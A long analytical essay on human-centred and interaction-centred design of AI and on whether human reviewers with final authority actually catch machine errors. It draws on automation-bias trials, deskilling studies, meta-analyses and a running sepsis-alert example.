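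Shneiderman accepts refusals of this kind. He warns against excessive human control as well as excessive automation, and approves of the interlock that prevents a pilot from engaging reverse thrust until sensors show that the aircraft is on the ground. On the danger of excessive automation, he cites US accident investigators, who wrote after a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 that adding automation "because we can" does not necessarily help people and automation work together. His version of human-centred design therefore sometimes lets a machine override its user, in which case authority lies with the people who set the limit, such as the hospital's pain team.

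The axes are also hard to apply precisely. Shneiderman puts anti-lock brakes among the devices with low human control, and later lists them as an example of high control combined with high automation. Both placements make sense, because the driver cannot control the brakes' rapid pulses, but the pulses help her control the car. He acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Until they have them, two teams could place the same alert in different quadrants and have no way to settle the disagreement.

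### From one user to a whole society

Wei Xu's human-centred AI extends human-centred design beyond the user interface. He wants AI that strengthens people's abilities without harming or replacing people, and he asks designers to combine technology, human factors and ethics. Xu argues that a project may harm people if it neglects ethics, that few will adopt it if it neglects human factors, and that it may lack innovation and fail to scale without good technology.

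Shneiderman rejects the idea that a computer can be a teammate. Xu allows AI to be a collaborator as well as a tool, provided that people keep the leading role and ultimate authority. His first reason is that, for the foreseeable future, AI alone won't handle many complex or unfamiliar situations. This reason gets weaker as AI improves, and it may already be weak for some narrow tasks. His other reason is that technology should serve people and remain under their control, which does not depend on whether people or machines perform better. Anyone who supports the rule only for the first reason should be willing to give it up wherever machines are more reliable than the people overseeing them.

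Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, extend human-centred AI to four levels. They build on research by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, who studied British coal mines around 1950 and found that new machinery had changed miners' working relationships and morale as well as how they dug coal. Trist and Bamforth concluded that employers should plan the social and technical sides of work together.

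At Xu and Gao's first level, an individual nurse uses the alert. The second is the organisation, where managers decide how many nurses work at night and who may prescribe. The third is the ecosystem of connected systems, such as the laboratory's software and the electronic patient record. The fourth is society, which includes the law and the public's view of what hospitals owe to patients. A good screen will not help much if the ward has too few nurses to respond to the alerts.

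Xu and Gao admit that most current practice is still at the first level. Xu, Gao and Dainoff (2023), in *An HCAI Methodological Framework (HCAI-MF)*, report that human-factors specialists often join a project after others have set the requirements, and that some teams get requirements from business clients instead of the system's users. The framework includes eight guiding principles and 19 approaches and methods to correct this. Their case study of shared driving in automated vehicles illustrates how a team might apply the framework, but it does not test whether using it leads to safer systems.

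Their principle on user control is that designers should let users understand, influence and control the AI's behaviour "when necessary". This is a weaker requirement than ultimate authority, and someone has to decide when control is necessary.

### Error as a fault of design

Human-centred designers trace most operators' mistakes to the design, by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People's attention, memory and speed have limits that training can change only so far.
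2. A system that demands more than people can give will produce mistakes, whoever operates it.
3. Designers can change the system more easily than they can change those limits.
4. They should therefore treat most operators' mistakes as results of the design, and change the design to prevent them.

Shneiderman takes a strong form of this view, writing that so-called human mistakes "should be seen as design failures". Billings is more moderate. He opens by calling human error the dominant cause of aircraft accidents, which is also the first premise of the technology-centred safety argument. But he concludes that automation should leave the pilot in command and make the system more resistant to error, so that people make fewer mistakes, and more tolerant of it, so that a mistake is less likely to end in an accident.

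The second premise is testable. If many different people make the same mistake with the same equipment, and stop making it when designers change the equipment, the design was a large part of the cause. The Detroit and Dallas crashes are suggestive but don't meet this test. The two crews apparently omitted the same kind of check, and dependable warnings had given them a reason to think the check mattered less, but most crews with the same warnings did not crash.

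The word "most" in the fourth step needs a count to support it, and neither Shneiderman nor Billings provides one. The claim also risks being true by definition. If every mistake that another design could have prevented is a design failure, nearly every mistake qualifies, because someone can usually imagine one more interlock. The claim is sensible advice to designers about where to look first, but this evidence is not enough to support it as a finding about what causes accidents.

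The account also fits awkwardly with the rule that people stay in charge. If human limits are so predictable, designers have a reason to block certain actions, as the pump and the reverse-thrust interlock do. A defender of the rule can answer that designers cannot foresee every situation, and that a person on the spot can respond to one nobody planned for. This is a good argument for an override in unfamiliar situations, but a weaker one in routine cases, where the designers have seen the problem many times and the operator may be tired.

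### Objections to starting from the user

Kim Vicente, an engineer who studied how people control complex systems, objected that users' preferences are the wrong starting point for some kinds of work. In what he called coherence domains, a system succeeds if it suits its users' aims and ideas, as a word processor does. In correspondence domains, whether an action works depends on physical facts. A nuclear reactor can overheat even when its operators believe it is safe, so a display that matches their beliefs can be dangerous if those beliefs are wrong.

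Hou and his colleagues illustrate this with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A control-room light showed that the system had signalled the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They misread the state of the plant and cut back the emergency water, and part of the reactor core melted.

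The accident supports Vicente's claim that displays in such places must represent the physical process truthfully. It is weaker evidence against human-centred design, because a team that had tested the panel with operators and simulated faults might well have discovered the problem with the light. ISO's first principle requires an understanding of tasks and environments as well as users, and a stuck valve is part of the environment. But the team would have to test whether operators can detect faults from the display, because operators may like a display and find it easy to read yet learn nothing from it about a leak.

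*Human-Centered Design 99% bad* (Miller, 2005), a post to a designers' mailing list, summarises the alternative that Vicente and the engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed. Designers should make the possibilities and constraints of the environment visible, so that people can work out what to do in their own situation. For the reactor, a display might show how much water was entering and leaving the cooling system. The sepsis alert also belongs to a correspondence domain, because a patient either has an infection or does not, so the screen has to lead nurses to the right patients even if they enjoy using it.

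Donald Norman's criticism attracted more attention because he was one of the pioneers of human-centred design. In *Human-centered design considered harmful*, Norman (2005) complained that designers had begun to accept the approach without thinking about it. Nova (2005), in *A shift in user-centered design?*, quotes passages in which Norman argues that a product tailored closely to one group may become worse for everyone else, and that a design that suits people today will be wrong tomorrow because the individual is "a moving target". Norman proposed that designers study the activity first.

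A calculation with invented figures illustrates the first charge. Suppose a nurse needs two minutes to check each of the 114 warnings, or 228 minutes for all of them. The nurses ask for a button that forwards a warning to the doctor on call, and using it takes ten seconds. The nurses' total falls to 19 minutes, and they rate the new version highly. But the doctor knows the patients less well and needs six minutes for each warning, or 684 minutes for all of them. The warnings now take up about three times as much staff time, yet the change would have looked like a success in a test with nurses alone.

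Human-centred designers can reply that the method already covers this. A practitioner on the blog peterme pointed out in *More from "The Don" Norman* (2005) that user-centred design already includes people's context and goals, although he granted that field research gives only a snapshot. ISO's process includes other stakeholders, who would include the doctor, and long-term monitoring would help with users who change. Xu and Gao's higher levels cover the organisation. These replies defend the written method better than common practice, which Xu and Gao themselves say still concentrates on individual users.

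Hou and his colleagues cite Norman's essay as evidence that human-centred design is insufficient. After hundreds of comments, Norman published a clarification, *HCD harmful?*, in which he denied that he had changed his position. He described all his work as moving towards products and services that truly fit human needs. His essay is therefore better evidence for widening human-centred design than for replacing it.

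A more recent objection concerns the label itself. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2026) defines AI as any relationship in which a technology appears to take over some human mental work. This includes the abacus, and also the alarm clock, which replaced the "knocker-uppers" people once paid to wake them. Guest argues that all AI is already centred on humans, because every such relationship involves people, as users or as hidden workers who prepare data and correct outputs. Calling a product human-centred therefore does not show whether it is good for anyone.

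Guest would sort these relationships by how they affect people's skills. *Enhancement* improves skills, *replacement* is neutral, and *displacement* harms them. A calculator saves time for an adult who can already add, but it can keep a child from learning to add. Similarly, the sepsis alert might help an experienced nurse but keep a new one from learning to recognise a deteriorating patient. An ordinary usability test would probably miss this difference, because both nurses might find the alert equally easy to use.

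Guest classifies large language models, image generators and chatbots as displacement in every case she considers, where they stand in for writing, art and companionship. This is hard to reconcile with the calculator, whose effect depends on who uses it and what that person already knows. A student who has a language model write an essay seems to have a different relationship with it from a fluent writer who uses it to help check a draft, even if the software is the same.

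Guest doubts that the label "human-centred" commits anyone to anything, and argues that a system has human values only where people actively uphold them. The reply that human-centred frameworks already include context and affected people does not really answer her. ISO's standard offers a partial answer because it includes a checklist for claims of conformance. An assessor can use the checklist to see whether a team involved users and tested the design, but not whether nurses were losing a skill.

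### What human-centred AI guidelines leave out

Thomas Herrmann of Ruhr University Bochum compared guidelines for human-centred AI with older principles for designing work and technology together. *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI* (Herrmann, 2024) covers publications from 2014 to 2024, although the preprint appeared only in July 2026. Herrmann searched Google Scholar with four combinations of terms and found 795 different items. Filtering by language, citations, title and content left 13 papers, and their reference lists led him to five more. From these 18 papers he extracted 44 aspects and sorted them into eight groups: transparency, fairness, autonomy, privacy, accountability, variance, benefits and well-being, and safety. Variance here means offering several outputs so that users can compare them and allow for mistakes.

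He set these beside eight socio-technical heuristics, or rules of thumb, that he and colleagues had earlier derived from 17 papers and checked against 306 problems in 13 workplaces and other settings.

The largest overlap was between transparency and the heuristic that people should be able to see how work is going. In the earlier study, lack of visibility accounted for over a fifth of the problems. Autonomy in the AI guidelines also resembles the older idea that people should be free to vary how they do a task.

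Each side also had gaps. The socio-technical tradition concentrated on people inside the system, such as employees, and paid too little attention to fairness towards outsiders. It also neglected how people build trust in a machine by exploring it and intervening in what it does. The AI guidelines looked mainly for technical solutions and neglected what an organisation can do to compensate for a fallible system. For example, a better explanation on the screen could help a nurse who doesn't understand a warning, but so could a colleague she can ring. Herrmann also criticises the guidelines for giving too little weight to how people keep changing a system as they use it.

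The comparison is Herrmann's own careful reading, and another researcher might have grouped the 44 aspects differently. He chose eight groups partly because that level of detail let him compare them with his own heuristics. Only one of the 13 original cases involved problems with AI. The gaps he found are in published guidance, and some organisations may already have filled them in practice.

Guidelines often ask for a stop button so that people stay in charge, but Herrmann warns that stopping an automated process completely can be risky if some of the people involved don't know that it has stopped. Suppose a nurse with full authority over the sepsis alert reasonably switches it off at two in the morning because of a faulty sensor, and the day shift takes its silence to mean that every patient is well. Herrmann prefers temporary interventions with limited effects that people can easily reverse,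 such as muting one sensor for an hour while the rest of the alert keeps running.

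## Whether a person in charge catches the machine's errors

Giving a nurse the power to overrule the sepsis software makes patients safer only if she rejects its output when it is wrong and accepts it when it is right. The correct outputs she might reject matter as much as the errors she would catch, because good software is right far more often than it is wrong, which gives her many more chances to overrule it mistakenly. Supporters of human final authority usually talk about the errors she would catch.

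### The arithmetic of overruling

A reviewer who corrects some of the software's errors can still raise the overall error rate by overturning correct answers. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient has an infection, overturning a wrong answer always produces the right one. Suppose the software gets 10% of these decisions wrong, and a reviewer overturns 30% of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. In 1,000 cases, the software makes 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 30 of them but also overturns 45 of the 900 correct answers. The final count is 115 errors, or 11.5%, compared with 10% for the software alone.

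In general, let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer overturns, and *f* the share of right outputs that she overturns. The final error rate is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*

and it is lower than *e* only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*). With *e* at 10% and *f* at 5%, she has to catch more than 45% of the errors before she does any good. Put more simply, more than half of her overrulings must be correct. In the example she overruled the software 75 times and was right in 30.

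The table shows the largest share of right outputs that a reviewer can overturn before she adds more errors than she removes.

| Software's error rate | If she catches every error | If she catches half | If she catches 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 2% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% |

If software is wrong 2% of the time, even a reviewer who catches every error improves accuracy only if she overturns fewer than about 2% of the correct outputs. A nurse who improved the results of a crude version of the software could therefore worsen those of a more accurate version by reviewing in the same way.

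The formula gives all errors equal weight, but no hospital would. The sepsis software in the earlier example makes 102 errors per 1,000 patients: four missed infections and 98 false warnings. Suppose the nurse dismisses 60 of the false warnings and two of the 16 correct ones. Errors fall from 102 to 44, but missed infections rise from four to six. The nurse has helped only if one missed infection is less bad than 30 false warnings.

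Deferring to the software can also be sensible. Suppose it is wrong in 2% of cases, the nurse working alone would be wrong in 10%, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 cases they would disagree 116 times, and she would be right in 18 of those and the software in 98. Overruling it every time would raise the error rate from 2% to 10%. To do better than the software, she needs a reason to think a particular disagreement is one of the 18. For example, she may have seen the patient walk down the corridor just before the sensor recorded his fast pulse, which could explain the reading.

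### Why people miss errors and reject good advice

Automation bias means following a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, describes two forms. Wrong advice can displace a clinician's correct judgement, or the clinician can miss a problem because no alert appeared. He cites research that found the bias especially strong in ambiguous or uncommon cases, under time pressure, and where the screen makes acceptance the default. Hospitals also most want the software's help with ambiguous cases and during busy shifts.

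The bias may not be specific to machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The doctors' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

Rare errors are hard to watch for, as Bainbridge argued about automated plants. If a nurse reviews 50 outputs a shift and 2% are wrong, she meets about one error per shift. If 0.1% are wrong, she meets about one every 20 shifts, and between errors she has little reason to think checking is worth her time. So *c* may well fall as the software improves, even though the table shows that she needs to become more selective.

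Checking also takes time. A doctor might sign a draft order for antibiotics in five seconds but need ten minutes to examine the patient and read the notes. With sixty drafts to sign, the doctor would need ten hours to check them all. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to an output as it becomes harder to verify.

People also reject advice they should have taken. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and misjudged how much the predictions overlapped with their own reading. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. The drift shows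 that reliance can change after a tool's launch, but not whether the judges or the tool were right.

### Experiments on professionals

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. According to Sánchez, the least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

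These figures fit the reviewer formula only roughly, because the grading scale has more than two values. The most experienced radiologists made errors on about 18% of cases where the advice was right and corrected about 45% of the wrong suggestions. The advice was wrong 30% of the time, so the formula gives a final error rate of about 29%, slightly lower than that of the advice alone. If they behaved the same way with a tool that was wrong 10% of the time, their error rate would be about 21%, twice the tool's. They might behave differently with a better tool, or with real patients. Sánchez notes that the tool's error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use and that nothing depended on the readings.

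A missing prompt can mislead people too. In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. In the sepsis example, a nurse might have noticed one of the four missed infections herself if she had not been relying on her phone to buzz.

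A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six. Doctors with unaltered recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors with altered ones, according to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

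The course clearly did not make the doctors immune to ChatGPT's errors, but every doctor in the trial had taken it, so we can't tell whether untrained doctors would have done worse. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. The loss of accuracy was serious, but the doctors were far from obeying blindly. If the whole gap between the groups arose in the three altered cases, doctors still got about 62% of those right, either because they rejected the advice or because they never asked for it.

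In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors complex written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, or written poor prompts, but the trial did not test either explanation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on patient-care tasks.

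AI assistance has a better record where a person can check it at a glance. A trial with 685 patients tested software that flags possible growths during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it. A large breast-screening trial also found more cancers with AI support. Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how much effort checking takes, since a doctor can look at a flagged patch of bowel in a moment, but verifying a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits the results above, but no trial has tested it directly.

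### People, AI and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They report results in Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring systems can be compared. A positive figure means the combination did better.

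| Comparison | Hedges' *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
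| The same, for tasks of creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

On average, adding the software would help a hospital that now relies on nurses alone (first row). But when the software already outperforms the nurses, a hospital deciding whether to let them overrule it should consider that human involvement made results worse on average (second row). In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision.

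Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the pattern with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the design and the AI's accuracy (73%) were the same across different tasks. People identified fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the AI's.

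If that is right, human final authority works best as a safety measure where people are still better than the machine. But average accuracy can hide rare disasters. A doctor who slightly lowers accuracy on routine orders may still be worth having if she stops an order that would have killed someone. Averages from short experiments cannot show how often that happens.

These experiments also cannot settle the case for any particular system. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that they predate frontier language models and mostly tested systems that sort cases into categories. Their results also varied enormously. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises most controlled studies of oversight for using artificial checking tasks. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates itself as new experiments appear, should help keep the evidence current.

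*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined the 74 papers that had reported these experiments. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice or feedback on which answers were correct. Only ten papers included conditions with that feedback. A nurse who never finds out which warnings were false has no way to learn when to distrust the software, so the pooled results may underestimate what experienced staff can do.

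### Skill after the machine is switched off

A person who relies on a machine may also lose the skill she needs to overrule it. The best-known evidence comes from four endoscopy centres in Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after.

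A drop of six percentage points would matter to patients, but the study cannot show that AI caused it, because the researchers looked back at records and did not assign anyone at random. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have been falling anyway. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that the drop remained after adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex, and that the Polish team concluded only that continuous exposure "might" reduce detection. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss lasts.

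A Norwegian trial then found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
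| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection after AI differed significantly from its detection before.

This is better evidence than the Polish study in one respect, because the researchers planned it in advance and followed the same doctors through all three phases. But the two studies measured different things. In the 685-patient trial, much of the benefit of AI came from adenomas of 5 mm or less. If doctors get worse at spotting these small growths, a count that starts at 5 mm could miss most of the decline. The experienced Norwegian doctors also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may never have depended on it. The less experienced ones were still learning during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last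 phase.

Bainbridge's mechanism therefore remains plausible in medicine, with one suggestive study for it and one against. A hospital that wants its nurses to be able to take over from the sepsis software would be unwise to assume either result. It could measure how well they recognise infections unaided before launch and again a year later.

### Responsibility without control

If reviewers often miss errors, it matters who is held responsible for them. In *Moral crumple zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. When such a system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if she had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's cases included Three Mile Island, where the misleading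 valve light contributed to the operators' mistakes.

Suppose the hospital requires a doctor to sign every antibiotic order that the sepsis software drafts, and gives her sixty an hour. On paper she is in the loop and has full authority, but she has only one minute for each order. If an order harms a patient with an allergy, the record shows her signature and the time, but it may show nothing about the manager who set the quota or the engineer whose software failed to read the allergy field.

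Elish's account of how people assign blame does not imply that operators are never at fault. A doctor who had ten minutes and signed without reading would deserve criticism. An investigator should ask what the doctor could have known and done in the time she had. The law can make her position worse. Sánchez notes that a clinician may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a correct one. He cites a September 2026 report that the body handling negligence claims for the health service in England had received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

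In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green extended the criticism from individual accidents to public policy by examining 41 policies that require or recommend such oversight. He argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, while the vendor and the agency's leaders escape responsibility. Green proposed that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the algorithm's use. Later work on oversight, such as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), cites both Green and Elish.

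Green's claim about people's abilities is too sweeping, since people did improve results in experiments where they were better than the AI. His claim about policy still holds, because many officials can adopt human oversight without showing that it works.

The European Union's AI Act partly addresses this problem. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act requires developers to design systems that people can oversee, and requires the organisations using those systems to assign competent people to oversee them. But only developers have a duty to make overseers aware of automation bias, although the bias also depends on workload, motivation and other conditions that the employer controls. For example, a software company that warns about over-reliance in its manual has no control over how many orders a doctor must sign.

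### Whether better support rescues the rule

A defender of human authority can reply that these results are evidence only against badly supported oversight, and that reviewers would do much better with good tools, enough time and proper training. This is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on the kind of support.

Explanations of the AI's outputs are the most popular remedy for missed errors, but on their own they have had disappointing results. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Many explanations are approximations that software produces after the prediction, and Sánchez warns that a persuasive one can increase trust without helping people tell right outputs from wrong ones. For example, the explanation "high risk because of raised pulse and temperature" sounds equally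 convincing whether the patient has an infection or has just climbed the stairs.

Berger and colleagues found more encouraging results when participants also learned the correct answers. When people had explanations without feedback, the combination did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When they had both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the uncertainty range included zero. The comparison is between studies that differed in other ways, and none of them varied feedback within an experiment. Feedback is also hard to provide on a ward, where laboratory results can take days. If a patient received antibiotics and recovered, nobody may ever know whether he had an infection.

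Another remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. Greengrass proposes inviting clinicians to record their provisional diagnoses and their confidence first, except in emergencies where delay could harm the patient. He has not yet tested the proposal. Suppose, for illustration, that the software is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, a nurse is wrong in 20%, and their errors are unrelated. They disagree in 260 cases, which the hospital sends to a doctor. If the doctor settles every disagreement correctly, only the 20 cases in which both were wrong remain, a final error rate of 2%. But the software is right in 180 of the 260, so the doctor has to settle more than 180 of them correctly, or about 69%, to beat the software alone.

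The doctor's errors and the machine's are probably related, because an infection with unusual symptoms can fool both. If both were wrong in 70 of 1,000 cases instead of 20, even a doctor who always chose correctly between their own judgement and the machine's could only bring the error rate down to 7%. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly argues that calibrated trust, or knowing when to rely on a machine, does not help if the machine's strengths and weaknesses closely match one's own. A second opinion is most useful when it draws on different information, such as the nurse's observations at the bedside.

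Selective review has the best direct evidence so far. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had 72 doctors with AI training diagnose six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

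So support can help, but the trial does not separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The light will also fail when the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT. Researchers planted errors in half the recommendations, and doctors who see errors much less often may stop looking at the light.

Under the reviewer formula, directing a reviewer's attention to selected cases could reduce errors. Suppose the software makes 20 errors in 1,000 cases, and a reviewer catches half of the errors she sees but overturns 5% of the right outputs. If she reviews everything, she corrects ten errors and introduces 49, so the total rises from 20 to 59. Suppose instead that a warning system sends her only 100 cases, which contain 14 of the errors. At the same rates, she corrects seven and introduces about four, so the total falls to about 17. The gain is small and depends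 entirely on the warning system picking the right cases.

A hospital could find out whether its reviewers pass this test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overseers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and face no career penalty for overriding it when managers also measure speed. Such cases would also help the hospital measure how well reviewers catch errors. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, a review of 1,000 real cases includes only about 20 errors. A nurse who caught ten of them could have a true catch rate from about 27% to 73%. A simulated ward with 200 wrong outputs mixed among many right ones would give much more precise estimates of both *c* and *f*, although nurses who know they are being tested may check more carefully than they would on a real night shift.

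## Interaction-centred design, with person and machine designed as one system

The number of errors a nurse catches when checking software depends partly on the software itself. She might catch most of them if it shows her which readings set off each warning, but few if it shows only a risk score. Interaction-centred designers conclude that performance and safety are properties of the nurse and the software together, so they design how the two exchange information, work and control.

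Their argument has four steps:

1. The outcome depends on what person and machine do together, and a test of either one alone does not predict it.
2. A change to one of them changes what the other does.
3. Designers should therefore plan the exchange between them, and the setting in which it happens, as one object.
4. The best division of work varies from moment to moment, so the plan has to let work and control move between them.

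The first two steps have good support. Doctors using GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone, and new monitors in operating theatres left staff with a setup routine that nobody had planned. The third step is reasonable, but it doesn't follow that the exchange is always the best place to spend money. If a loose sensor causes most of the false warnings, the hospital should buy a better sensor. The fourth step is the boldest, because a fixed division of work has the advantage that everybody knows what it is.

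### Joint systems before the 2010s

Hou dates interaction-centred design to the 2010s, but its central idea is about thirty years older. It grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island, because safety theories of the time could not explain how trained operators had become so confused about what was happening inside their plant. In 1983 Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed a field called cognitive systems engineering. Its basic unit is the *joint cognitive system*, in which people and machines are analysed together as one system that perceives, decides and acts. Hollnagel and Woods wanted a new name partly because they thought Norman's "cognitive engineering" focused too much on the interaction between people and computers.

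An airliner cockpit shows why it matters whether we study the person alone or the person and equipment together. Before landing, pilots look up the right speeds for the aircraft's weight and mark them on the rim of the airspeed dial with small sliding markers called speed bugs. During the approach, they only have to see whether the needle has reached a marker. A psychologist who tested the pilots' memory for the speeds might find it poor, yet the pilots, dial and markers together retain the speeds very reliably.

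In 1995 John Flach and Cynthia Dominguez proposed moving from user-centred to *use-centred design*, in which designers consider the user, the instrument and the goal together. On the ward, the "use" would be finding and treating an infection in time, and the nurse's preferences would matter as far as they affected that. Norman made a similar proposal ten years later, to study the activity first.

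Gary Klein, Woods and colleagues asked in 2004 and 2005 what a machine would need to work as a member of a team. People who work together rely on *common ground*, the knowledge and assumptions that each of them has and expects the others to have. It goes out of date as events move on, so they have to keep repairing it. They also have to be able to predict and direct one another, and they agree, usually without saying so, to keep the others informed and to warn them if they cannot continue. The night nurse who switched off a faulty alert had lost common ground with the day shift, who took the alert's silence as a good sign, and the software did nothing to restore it.

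Engineers also began building such systems early. In the early 1980s, the US Air Force started developing the Pilot's Associate, a set of programs meant to share an understanding of the mission with one another and with the pilot (Miller, 2006). Hou's own framework also predates the decade he gives. In *Development of a Generic Design Framework for Intelligent Adaptive Systems*, Hou, Gauthier and Banbury (2007) reviewed existing approaches because designers of these systems had no established guidelines. The labels overlapped. A NASA memorandum on adaptive automation gives human-centred design as its main focus, then specifies a "team-centered perspective" for the design.

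According to Puscas, researchers looked more closely at collaboration in the 2010s, and machines became able to adapt more quickly. Hou's date is therefore more accurate for the tools and the label than for the idea.

### Methods for designing the exchange

In *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures*, a study of power grids, railways and air traffic, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues (2025) write that there is no general "cookbook" yet for designing interaction between people and automation. After a railway breakdown, for example, the AI could suggest a new timetable for the dispatcher to check, or the dispatcher could suggest one for the AI to check. To design exchanges like this, they recommend combining two methods, ecological interface design and the Joint Control Framework. Co-author Jonas Lundberg helped create the Joint Control Framework, so the team is partly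 recommending its own work.

Vicente and Rasmussen proposed *ecological interface design* as an alternative to starting from users' preferences. The interface displays the constraints of the work, including physical laws and people's purposes and rules, and shows how one quantity affects another. Designers first describe these constraints without considering who will do the work, since a law of physics applies to both. They add the abilities and limits of people and machines later.

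For the sepsis alert, one useful constraint is that average blood pressure roughly equals the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels. Sepsis can widen the vessels, which lowers the resistance. If resistance falls by 30%, the heart has to pump about 43% more blood per minute to keep the pressure the same. If the volume per beat doesn't change, a pulse of 70 would have to rise to 100. An ordinary screen would show a normal blood pressure and a fairly fast pulse as separate numbers, but an ecological display would connect them, so the nurse could see that the pressure may be normal only because the heart is working harder.

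This is easier for a power grid than for a patient. Engineers know how much current a line can carry, but ward equipment doesn't usually measure the resistance of blood vessels, so the display would have to use an estimate and label it as one.

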